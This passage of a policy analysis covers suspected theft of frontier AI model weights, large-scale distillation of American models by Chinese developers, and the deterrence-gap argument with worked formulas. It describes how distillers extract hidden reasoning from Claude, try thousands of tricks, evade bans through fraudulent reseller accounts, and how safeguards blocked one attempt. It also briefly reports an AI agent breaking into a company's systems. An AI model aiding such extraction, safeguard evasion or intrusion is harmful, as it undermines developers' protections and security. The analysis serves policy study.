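The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international group of experts, found no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025. None appears to have come to light since. The Next Web mentions other recent criminal cases alongside Ding's, but they involve chips. Taiwanese prosecutors detained an Nvidia employee in a smuggling investigation, and the co-founder of the server maker Super Micro faces charges over exports to China.

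Fear of weight theft rests largely on other attacks by Chinese hackers. Lohn cites Operation Aurora in 2009, in which Chinese hackers stole intellectual property from American technology companies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of distilling their models, but distillation does not involve taking the weights.

### Why the lack of public cases proves little

A developer that discovers a theft has reasons to keep it quiet. Customers may leave, investors may lose confidence, and rivals would learn that the company's defences failed. Anthropic confirmed the Mythos investigation only after a news organisation had reported the access. Intelligence agencies also have reason to keep quiet, because announcing a theft they learned of by watching the thief could lose them the source.

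Some thefts may also go undetected. Google had Ding's uploads in its logs for more than a year and a half before it understood them, even though he was not especially careful. Court cases give a skewed picture because they involve people who were careless enough to get caught and stayed within reach of American police.

If most thefts of frontier model weights would stay hidden, the lack of a publicly confirmed case is only weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that someone has stolen a frontier model's weights, and that seven such thefts in ten would stay hidden from the public. If no theft has happened, there will be no confirmed case. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, then lowers the analyst's estimate to (0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 1), or about 23%. If nine thefts in ten would stay hidden, the estimate falls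 only to 28%. These inputs are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But however many thefts would stay hidden, the estimate never rises above the original 30%, so secrecy can explain why the public has not heard of a theft without being evidence that one took place.

A Chinese developer is unlikely to be selling a stolen copy of a recent American model under its own name. Such a copy would perform at the frontier, but the best Chinese models trail the frontier by roughly six to eight months. An intelligence service could still be keeping a stolen model for its own hackers, or a laboratory could be studying one for ideas.

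### Why the motive is growing

Lohn told the commission that until recently China had limited reason to steal AI. He thought this was changing because the leading models had become useful for hacking and developers had begun to withhold some of them. A foreign government can usually find a way to try a model that is sold to the public, so it has less need to steal it. But if the developer withholds a model because it is dangerous, theft or illicit access becomes the only way to use it or prepare against it.

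Developers also hold lists of the thousands of unrepaired software flaws their AI systems have found, and a thief may find these lists easier to use than a model. Lohn says that Anthropic has not released its full list because the volume has overwhelmed the company. A thief who took such a list could break into other people's computers without the chips needed to run the model that found the flaws. Repairs can take a long time to reach the machines that need them, so many entries would stay useful for months.

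Stolen blueprints leave out the engineers' experience. China's government has long sought that experience by pursuing the engineers themselves, through recruitment schemes such as the Thousand Talents programme and, Lohn says, through coercion. He points out that companies are now writing down how they work so that AI agents can do more of it, which is gradually turning some of that experience into files. An intruder may increasingly be able to get part of it over a network.

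Chinese developers may match a withheld model within a year, so stealing it might gain them only a few months. Beijing also wants to avoid depending on American technology, which is a reason not to build products on a stolen model but a much weaker reason not to use one for espionage. Even a few months' lead could be valuable for espionage, because Kimi K3 fell far short of the best American models in the Chrome tests of July 2026.

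AI is also making break-ins easier. Lohn describes a Chinese attacker who combined about twenty AI models, including Anthropic's, in a campaign against real victims. The tools were ordinary, but the AI could keep trying different approaches. This weakens a basic assumption of network security, that an intruder who gets past one layer of defence will fail at another. In April 2026 Lohn still considered the danger "more hypothetical than realized". Six months later, if the reports are accurate, Cathedral's agent broke into the systems of a leading AI company in less than half a day.

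## What is large-scale distillation, and how much of China's progress does it explain?

There is far more public evidence that Chinese developers train their models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation, than that any of them has stolen a model's weights. By September 2026 Anthropic had counted nearly 190 million exchanges with its Claude models in distillation campaigns that it attributes to five Chinese companies. That month three American security agencies called distillation the "core" of Chinese companies' AI development, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Distillation very probably makes Chinese models better and gets them finished sooner, but it only works on top of a capable model, and nobody has measured how much of China's progress it accounts for.

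### How one model learns from another

Developers train a language model in two phases. During pretraining, the model acquires broad knowledge by learning to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, including much of the public internet. During post-training, developers refine it with good examples and practice on difficult problems. Distillation can help in both phases, but most of the campaigns American companies have described were for post-training.

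A distiller first decides what the new model, called the student, should learn, and writes questions to match. To improve the student's coding, the distiller needs a large and varied set of programming tasks. Any one question looks like an ordinary request. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive through hundreds of coordinated accounts.

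The distiller sends these questions to the stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers. The most valuable answers include the teacher's step-by-step reasoning, because the student model can learn a method from it as well as a result. American developers hide most of this reasoning or show only a summary, so distillers look for ways to extract it. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a company that sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different trick, and then built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

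Next, the distiller throws out bad material. A program can run code to see whether it works, or compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution. For other tasks, a strong model can remove duplicates, correct errors and score what remains. Anthropic attributed to Zhipu more than 3 million exchanges that took place over ten days in June 2026, and most of them were for cleaning up answers Zhipu had already collected.

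The surviving answers become training data for supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the student's weights so that each saved answer becomes more likely. If x is the question and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ are the tokens of the answer, training reduces

−[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)],

where p is the probability that the student gives to each token after seeing the question and the tokens before it. The total reaches zero only if the student is certain to reproduce the answer. When Google researchers introduced distillation in 2015, the student could learn from the teacher's full list of probabilities, including how likely the teacher considered the alternatives. A customer of a commercial model usually sees only the text, and so learns less from each answer.

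The teacher model can also grade the student's work. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a problem several times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. CNAS points out that checking a sum takes no intelligence, but judging whether someone has converted a large program to another language without breaking any of its features takes a very capable model. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric for this purpose. Because the student learns from its own attempts, it is not limited to imitating the teacher. A grade of a few tokens may also be more useful than a long answer, so the volume of text is a poor guide to what a campaign achieved.

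Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small, open example in a November 2024 paper. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples, according to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because they can pay for one expensive query and reuse the answer many times.

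### What distillation cannot replace

Chinese campaigns have mostly targeted coding, data analysis, logical reasoning and "agentic" work, in which a model uses software tools to complete long tasks. These skills transfer well because a written record of the work shows most of what the student model has to do. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains in these skills with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected, but it gives no figures.

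To learn from such records, the student must already be a strong pretrained model. Helen Toner, who leads a Georgetown University research centre and was on OpenAI's board until 2023, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training but cannot be used to steal a whole model. A distiller must therefore build a pretrained model or download someone else's. Building one takes trillions of words of text, a great many chips, and engineers who can keep a long training run from failing. Answers from American models provide neither the chips nor the knowledge of how to design an efficient model.

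A distiller also cannot directly copy what the teacher model refuses to show. Anthropic reports that before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to distill the cyber skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model. Zhipu gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and it switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. This protection is only partial. Anthropic also found that improvements in a student model's general reasoning can carry over to dangerous subjects that the collected answers hardly mention.

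### The market for resold access

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese users buy access from resellers known as "transfer stations". A reseller opens large numbers of accounts, often with false identities or stolen payment cards, and passes its customers' requests through servers in places such as Hong Kong and Singapore. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic bans an account, a new one replaces it.

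Reselling access is a sizeable retail business. CNAS found that the most popular Claude reseller on Chinese shopping platforms had made more than 50,000 sales, and that another reseller lists the cost of bans among its operating expenses. Many customers only want help with programming or translation, and distillers' requests are hard to spot among theirs. Legitimate routing services, which give software developers a single connection to many models, can also hide distillers unintentionally. These services send requests under their own credentials and spread them across several American hosts, so no host sees a whole campaign.

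Some resellers also save their customers' conversations and sell them. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company SenseTime trained on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors. MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. The reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, which led Anthropic to conclude that its purpose was to collect conversations. A developer that buys transcripts never has to contact the American company, so it may not appear in that company's count of who is distilling its models.

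### What American companies have reported

The first accusations concerned DeepSeek, whose V3 model often identified itself as ChatGPT. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Yusuf Mahmood (2026), who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, cites this as a sign of large-scale distillation. This is weak evidence, because ChatGPT's answers were common online by then and the web text used to train any model would have included some.

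Better evidence came in February 2026. Just Security reports that OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically harvesting answers. Google described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning but did not name those responsible. On 23 February Anthropic reported over 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Details of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

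Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the 16 million exchanges contained between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI put the set of examples used to fine-tune DeepSeek's R1 at 6.4 billion tokens. A third of the February total would be 8 to 21 times as large as that set, not larger "by orders of magnitude", as CNAS says. The three companies' shares of the total were also very unequal. At Lambert's rate of tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.4 billion and 3.8 billion tokens, less than the R1 set, while MiniMax's come to at least 120 billion. The February figures are therefore strong evidence against MiniMax but show only a small campaign by DeepSeek.

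On 16 April the House Select Committee on China published its investigation of how China acquires American AI. In the announcement, *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026), the committee accused China of extracting capabilities through "industrial-scale fraud". A week later the White House accused Chinese entities of the same conduct in its April memorandum. CNAS notes that the committee also found large resellers sending traffic over the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom, two state-linked carriers. This gives the Chinese state a possible way to read the traffic.

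In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. In September Anthropic published much larger counts.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | 151 million | May to July |
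| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | none | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, but they cover periods too different in length for a fair ranking of the companies. DeepSeek averaged more than 860,000 exchanges a day over two weeks, about half of Alibaba's daily average over three months. Alibaba's count also partly overlaps with the one in the June accusation, so adding the two would count some exchanges twice.

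The companies also used Claude for purposes besides training student models. Alibaba had Claude help build its training systems, which is closer to engineering work than to distillation. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. Over ten days Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests this way, and it saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Some of those customers would have been judging Claude when they thought they were judging Moonshot's Kimi. One of them, whom Anthropic believes to be linked to the Chinese military, unknowingly sent Claude footage from a surveillance operation in Chengdu.

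Almost all of these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and has long campaigned for chip export controls. In February Anthropic argued that people wrongly treat Chinese progress as proof that the controls fail, when much of that progress depends on American models. Attributing more of the progress to distillation strengthens this argument. But it is hard to see why the company would invent campaigns in such detail, and the findings are embarrassing because they show how easily banned customers return.

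Chinese documents provide some independent evidence. Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, found more than 80 papers and patents in which researchers with military links had used American models' outputs, according to Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026). In one, members of a military intelligence and cyber unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run inside military networks. A later Reuters review covered more than 300 documents, including an Alibaba paper on training smaller Qwen models with material from GPT-4. These records show that distillation from American models is widespread and often quite open. But many of the published examples involve older teacher models and small student models, so they are weak evidence of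 how Chinese companies build their best models.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of building web pages, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Kratsios said Moonshot had built an internal platform to do this, which switched quickly between ways of reaching American models. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions. Moonshot replied that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, according to TechCentral.

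Some researchers doubted Kratsios because of the dates. Fable 5 had been open to the public only since 1 July, according to *White House tech policy chief accuses Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (2026) in the newsletter Shopifreaks, which cites TechCrunch. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it had about two weeks, which is far too short to pretrain a model as large as K3 but might be enough for a last round of fine-tuning or grading. MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model shows that a company with a working pipeline can start collecting outputs from a new teacher model within a day.

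Anthropic's own account also gives reason to doubt the security agencies' statement in September that Moonshot had taken "significant" data from Fable 5 to train K3. Anthropic says that its September cases of misuse involved Fable only once, and the attempt on Fable that it describes was Zhipu's. Moonshot's forwarded requests went overwhelmingly to Opus, the next model down. The two accounts could both be true, since Moonshot could have reached Fable through a cloud company, where Anthropic sees little of what customers do, or bought transcripts from a reseller. Kratsios's description of an internal platform also suggests that the government has sources inside or close to Moonshot, but outsiders cannot check what those sources reported.

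Bessent pointed to a more promising kind of evidence when he said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. Moonshot said it would publish K3's weights, so independent researchers could check the model for watermarks if officials explained what they had found. Such traces would show where some of the training text came from, but not how much it had improved the model.

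Moonshot's answer does not rule out distillation, because a company can benefit from both distillation and a better architecture. Architecture mostly affects how efficiently a model runs and learns, while distillation supplies examples of good work. K3 very probably learned something from Claude, given the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot between May and July. The case that it learned much from Fable in particular is weak. Moonshot admitted that K3 had a "noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

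### The agencies' claim that distillation is the core

The NSA, CISA and FBI issued the most sweeping official statement on 8 September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies conclude that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' work on AI models.

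Some details of the agencies' account conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve models came out after that, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5. Three of them, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after the period the agencies give.

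The agencies may have meant later versions of the models, since DeepSeek kept updating both during 2025 and released the later versions of V3 under nearly the same name. But it was the original R1 that shocked the stock market and persuaded many Americans that China had caught up. That version could have learned from GPT-4o or o1, but not from models that did not exist yet.

The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a licence allowing almost any use. Training on its answers may well be distillation, but it is hardly theft. These errors suggest that the agencies assembled the lists carelessly. The document still has some value, because its account of MiniMax and Moonshot broadly agrees with Anthropic's and the NSA may have intelligence that companies lack.

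The reasoning behind the word "core" is also weak. NSA, CISA and FBI infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale doesn't show how much the collected data helped the companies. Even the scale is uncertain. At Lambert's rate, the exchanges in Anthropic's September disclosure would contain between 1.8 and 4.8 trillion tokens, while the agencies refer only to billions. Either the exchanges were much shorter than Lambert assumed, or the agencies were counting something narrower.

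The agencies have a stronger case that DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million training cost is misleading, because it leaves out whatever the company spent on distilled data. The figure also excludes the research and failed experiments that came before the final training run, as DeepSeek acknowledged, so it would be too low even if the company had never distilled anything.

The claim about the Chinese government is cautious and plausible. Chinese policy openly encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for factories, and eight government agencies endorsed it in an industrial plan in January 2026. NDTV reports that these documents do not tell companies to distil American models. According to one person familiar with the discussions, Chinese developers have recently asked their regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins. If so, officials know about the practice,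 but this does not show that they direct it.

### Chinese progress without American answers

To find out how much distillation contributes, a researcher would have to train the same Chinese model twice, once with answers from American models and once without. CNAS explains that nobody outside the companies can do this because the starting model and the training data are private, the distilled answers are scattered across several American hosts, and two full training runs would be very expensive.

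Smaller experiments show that distillation can have a large effect. In its paper on R1, DeepSeek tried two ways of improving a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. Large-scale reinforcement learning raised the model's score on a set of American competition maths problems to 47%, while fine-tuning it on R1's answers raised the score to 73%. But the teacher was DeepSeek's own model, and a leading Chinese model has less to learn from Claude than a small model has to learn from R1. DeepSeek also concluded that advancing beyond AI's existing limits might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI has measured gains on specific benchmarks from distillation in public models, but CNAS describes those measurements as limited.

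Those who think distillation matters a great deal therefore rely on indirect arguments. CNAS reasons that companies in such a competitive market would not run these campaigns unless they were worthwhile. That is probably right, but distillation is cheap compared with the alternatives, so even a modest benefit would justify it. CNAS also quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, who said that Chinese AI companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts". His statement is stronger evidence, because Chinese researchers have little reason to exaggerate their industry's dependence on American models.

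Mahmood points to the steady lag of Chinese models behind American ones. He argues that independent innovation would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern, while distillation naturally would, because a student model has to wait for its teacher's release. But the lag has not been very regular, with Epoch AI's estimates ranging from 4 to 14 months. Chinese developers can also follow American ones by reading their papers, hiring their former staff and pursuing whatever has been shown to work, which would also produce a lag. Mahmood concedes that the size of distillation's contribution is hard to estimate.

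Chinese models come closer to American models in science and programming than on abstract puzzles. Distillation would explain this pattern, but so would a decision to spend scarce resources on commercially useful skills.

*How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk 2026) argues that distillation explains less of China's progress than many people in Washington would like to believe. Fedasiuk credits R1's efficiency mainly to a change in DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, and says that Moonshot developed its own method for coordinating large groups of AI agents. He thinks stopping distillation would slow China's progress but not stop it, though he still wants Washington to be ready to sanction Chinese companies that commit large-scale fraud to get access. Toner also considers distillation unlikely to be the main reason China keeps up, and thinks several other factors matter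 at least as much.

A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason China has narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

How much Chinese developers would lose without access to American models' answers depends largely on what they would use instead. They could generate training examples with their own models, pay experts to write them, or learn from other Chinese companies' open-weight models, some of which were themselves trained on American models' answers. These substitutes would take more time and use more of China's scarce computing power. They would probably work well for skills that Chinese models already have and poorly for skills that only the newest American models have. Losing access would therefore hurt Chinese developers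 most just after American companies released models with new skills.

Fedasiuk's view fits this evidence better than the agencies' does. Chinese companies have shown that they can pretrain very large models and make them run efficiently, which answers from American models cannot explain. But they have also gone to great trouble to obtain those answers, and the known experiments suggest that good answers help a lot in later training. A real test would require American companies to cut off most distillation while China's chip supply stayed the same. The delays to some Chinese models reported in November 2026 are not such a test, because Washington was tightening chip controls at the time.

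## What is the deterrence gap, and does the argument for it hold?

The deterrence-gap argument is that Chinese actors keep taking American AI capabilities because they gain a lot and risk little. It applies fairly well to companies that distil American models, because these companies have customers, investors and property to lose. It applies poorly to intelligence services, because threats have rarely stopped governments from spying on each other, so stopping their theft depends mostly on security. The weakest part is the conclusion that the United States is losing its lead because of theft, since nobody has measured how much theft has reduced that lead.

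### The argument in four steps

1. A frontier capability costs a great deal to develop and little to copy.
2. Those who copy one face small and uncertain penalties.
3. They therefore carry on.
4. The country that pays for the research therefore loses its advantage.

Jason Matheny of RAND has compared the cost of stealing a model, a few million dollars, with the cost of building one, hundreds of millions. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* adds that training takes chips that export controls are meant to keep from rivals, so stealing a finished model could be much more attractive than building one.

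Joe Khawam applies the argument to distillation in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. He describes the distiller's position as "high expected benefit and near-zero expected cost", and calls this a policy failure that companies' technical defences cannot fix. American developers spend billions on training and earn it back through subscriptions and access fees. They can do this only while their models have abilities that rivals' models lack, and Chinese companies undermine that advantage when they extract those abilities and give the results away.

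Fred Heiding and Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, make the broadest version of the argument in *America's Endangered AI* (2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. They write that "failed cyber deterrence" has encouraged further aggression and let foreign competitors build industries on stolen technology, though they do not use the phrase "deterrence gap". Much of their evidence predates the current AI boom. They cite a catalogue of more than 300 severe cases of Chinese cyber-espionage and intellectual property theft between 1995 and 2024, and say that the United States failed to protect its technology in every one. But a list of thefts leaves out attempts that failed and thefts that were deterred, so it cannot show how often defences or threats worked.

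The House Select Committee on China concluded in April 2026 that deterrence was failing because export crimes were hard to prove, enforcement was short of resources, and the rewards of smuggling were higher than ever. The report's phrase "a tolerable cost of doing business" refers to exporters, brokers and freight companies that break export controls, not to Chinese developers that distil American models. This matters because a penalty on the seller may cost nothing to whoever obtains the technology. Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, agreed to pay more than $140 million for supplying a Chinese military university through front companies, but the university paid none of that penalty.

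Copying is easiest when the target is a file of model weights, while distillation and the use of stolen secrets take more work. The claim that penalties are small was close to true in early 2026, and the later penalties in the Linwei Ding case did not fall on any leading Chinese developer.

The committee also treats the growing number of cases as a sign that deterrence is failing. But the number would also grow if the technology had become more valuable or investigators were looking harder, and it leaves out thefts that penalties prevented. The cases show that existing penalties do not stop everyone, but those penalties may still deter some people.

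### A worked example

The argument depends on how thieves weigh costs and benefits, which a simple formula can make clearer. A thief who cares only about money expects to gain from an attempt if

pV − C − qP > 0,

where p is the chance of success, V is the value of the stolen capability to the thief, C is the cost of the operation, q is the chance of punishment and P is the size of the penalty. To deter the thief, the penalty must therefore be larger than (pV − C)/q.

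As an illustration, suppose that the stolen capability is worth $300 million to the thief (V), the attempt has a 10% chance of success (p) and costs $5 million (C), and the chance of punishment is 5% (q). Before any penalty, the attempt has an expected value of 0.1 × $300 million − $5 million = $25 million. Since the thief expects punishment only one time in twenty, the penalty must exceed $500 million to deter the attempt. If better security halves the chance of success and doubles the cost of the operation, the expected value falls to $5 million, and any penalty above $100 million is enough.

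| Illustrative case | V | p | C | q | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $300m | 10% | $5m | 5% | $500m |
| Punishment twice as likely | $300m | 10% | $5m | 10% | $250m |
| Better security | $300m | 5% | $10m | 5% | $100m |
| Better security, punishment twice as likely | $300m | 5% | $10m | 10% | $50m |
| Starting case, more valuable model | $1bn | 10% | $5m | 5% | $1.9bn |
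| Better security, more valuable model | $1bn | 5% | $10m | 5% | $800m |

Defence and punishment therefore support each other, because better security lowers the penalty needed to deter theft. A government that could never impose a $500 million penalty on a foreign company might manage $100 million. In the starting case, each $1 million added to the cost of an operation lowers the necessary penalty by $20 million, because the thief pays for every operation but expects to be punished for only one in twenty. If security cut the chance of success to about 3% and the operation cost $10 million, the attempt would lose money even without a penalty.

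The last two rows, however, show that the same defences and penalties deter less as models become more valuable. Deterring theft of the $1 billion model requires a larger penalty than deterring theft of the $300 million model, even though the $1 billion model has better security.

Defenders can also try to reduce V. In the White House memorandum of April 2026, Michael Kratsios wrote that companies which build on distilled answers have "fragile foundations" and should have little confidence in the models they produce (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Anthropic's routine for sabotaging models that copy its product has the same purpose. But such a warning deters distillers only if they find it plausible, and several have since released models that sell well.

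The inputs are different for distillation, because a campaign is cheap and nearly certain to collect something. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a campaign costs $10 million and has a 90% chance of gaining something worth $50 million. Its expected value before any penalty is $35 million. To deter it, the penalty would have to exceed $700 million if the chance of punishment were 5%, but only $70 million if the chance were 50%. American developers already name the companies they believe are responsible, so the chance of punishment depends largely on whether Washington decides to act.

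### Where the formula fails

*Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (Nye, 2017) defines deterrence as making people believe that the harm an act brings them will exceed the benefit they expect from it. Deterrence therefore depends on the thief's own estimates of p and q. A secret defence may stop a theft, but it cannot discourage an attempt because the thief doesn't know about it.

The penalty also has to depend on the theft, because a threat gives a company no reason to stop stealing if it expects the same treatment either way. Zhipu, for example, was already on the Entity List when it ran its distillation campaign of June 2026, so the threat of being listed could not have deterred it. Khawam therefore wants each new American measure to come with clear conditions for lifting it, such as the company dismantling its networks of false accounts.

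A thief can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. Halving the chance per attempt lowers that only to 40%. Security therefore mostly delays a patient thief, unless it makes each attempt not worth the risk.

The most serious problem is that states also steal for reasons other than money. An intelligence service may want a model mainly for hacking, and may value keeping the theft secret so that the victim does not change its defences. Suppose a government would pay $3 billion for that advantage. Even with the better security in the table, the penalty would have to exceed $2.8 billion to deter the theft, and would have to hurt the people who ordered it.

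A model could also be worth less to Beijing than American analysts assume, if Chan is right that general intelligence is not Beijing's goal. And a stolen model loses value quickly. AI Frontiers points out that a close follower trying to take the lead would have to steal models before their release, since a public model is already months old.

### Can threats stop a government from spying?

Many specialists think threats will not deter this kind of theft. Godefrey (2022), a British government analyst writing in the CIA's journal, argues in *Shape or Deter?* that threats will not persuade intelligence agencies to stop breaking into networks, because an agency that stopped would be failing at its job. Lawfare's *The Intelligence Contest in Cyberspace* notes that hardly anyone expects a state to use violence to stop espionage, which makes threats of violence hard to believe. An analysis published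 by Russia Matters says that states should not try to deter spying, because it is a routine part of relations between them.

American officials have sometimes said much the same. After hackers allegedly based in China stole the personnel records of millions of federal employees, James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, said "you have to kind of salute the Chinese" and added that the United States would have done the same. That makes it difficult for the United States to threaten China convincingly over such theft.

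Godefrey proposes instead to influence how a rival spies. Defenders deceive the rival and expose and disrupt its operations, while diplomats make clear which targets are off limits. For example, a government might treat spying on its military networks as unwelcome but expected, and the theft of test data from a virology laboratory as intolerable. By the same logic, Washington could tolerate attempts to read an AI executive's email but treat copying frontier model weights as a reason to escalate.

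Specialists disagree about how explicit such a line should be. Heiding and Inglis want Washington to declare that it will treat large-scale theft of AI technology as a strategic attack and respond with sanctions, prosecutions and, if necessary, cyber operations. Vytautas Keršanskas, a Lithuanian defence adviser whom Godefrey cites, advises against revealing the exact threshold, because rivals will go right up to it. But a rival is unlikely to respect a limit it doesn't know about. An explicit line seems better for model weights, since copying them is a distinct and recognisable act, though a thief might stay below the threshold by taking algorithmic secrets instead.

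The United States has traditionally distinguished between spying for national security, which it regards as regrettable but normal, and theft to enrich companies, which it regards as unacceptable. In 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed to forbid commercial theft, with partial success at best. Advanced AI makes this distinction harder to maintain because the same stolen model weights could help both a military hacking unit and a Chinese software company.

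### Deterrence without nuclear logic

Nye, a Harvard political scientist, was more hopeful. He thought the Cold War had given people the wrong idea of deterrence. Nuclear deterrence has to work every time, but governments deter crime imperfectly and still consider the effort worthwhile. Nye thought most hostile activity on computer networks was more like crime.

The comparison with crime works well for distillation but less well for the theft of weights. A city is better off with half as many burglaries, and half as many distillation campaigns would likewise give Chinese developers fewer useful answers. Partial deterrence is less useful against the theft of weights, because a developer can't reverse even a single theft of its best model.

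Entanglement is one of two ways to discourage an attack that Nye described besides punishment and denial. A country holds back because attacking would damage a relationship it depends on. Nye argues in The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* that this can affect the calculations of a major state such as China. Entanglement also restrains the United States, because China can restrict exports of critical minerals that American industry needs, which makes American threats less believable.

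The other is a norm, a shared sense that some conduct is wrong. American companies have an awkward history here because they trained their own models on material scraped from the internet, and copyright owners have sued several of them. When Anthropic complained about distillation in February 2026, Elon Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Khawam answers that the distillers used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, that copyright owners can sue American developers in American courts, and that the US government's security interest does not depend on those companies' innocence. This is a reasonable defence of punishment, but it does less to establish a norm, because the other side must also see the conduct as wrong, and Chinese policy openly encourages distillation as a technique.

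Nye and Godefrey disagree less than they appear to. Nye counts stronger defences as a form of deterrence, while Godefrey would call much the same work "shaping". Both accept that spying will continue and that a defender can make it less rewarding. US Cyber Command's doctrine of "persistent engagement", continuously confronting hostile hackers wherever they operate, fits either view. In the formula, it lowers the thief's chance of success and raises the cost of an operation, even if no penalty follows.

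### Knowing whom to punish

Early attributions can be wrong. Nye recalls that many people blamed Russia for the theft of 76 million addresses from JPMorgan Chase, but the Justice Department later identified the culprits as a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American. Hackers can route an attack through servers in several countries or leave false clues, and finding the computer they used does not reveal who gave the order.

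Nye argues, however, that attribution is a matter of degree and that different audiences need different amounts of it. A government wants to be fairly sure before it retaliates, but it can draw on spies and intercepted messages as well as technical traces. The attackers know what they did but not how much the victim has found out, so they can never be certain that a denial will work. The public may need evidence that the government would prefer to keep secret. When the United States blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, many technical experts doubted it. A leak suggesting that American spies had access to North Korean networks convinced some of them but exposed a valuable source.

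Kratsios faced a similar choice in July 2026, when he accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable but did not publish the government's evidence. Information that is enough to justify sanctions inside the government may not persuade allies or Chinese companies that the accusation is fair.

Theft is also harder to attribute than coercion. Blagden, of the University of Exeter, argues that anonymity matters less when an attacker is trying to force a concession, because the victim can infer from the demand what the attacker cares about and threaten it. A thief who copies a file makes no demand, which is another reason to rely on denial to protect weights.

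### Companies have more to lose

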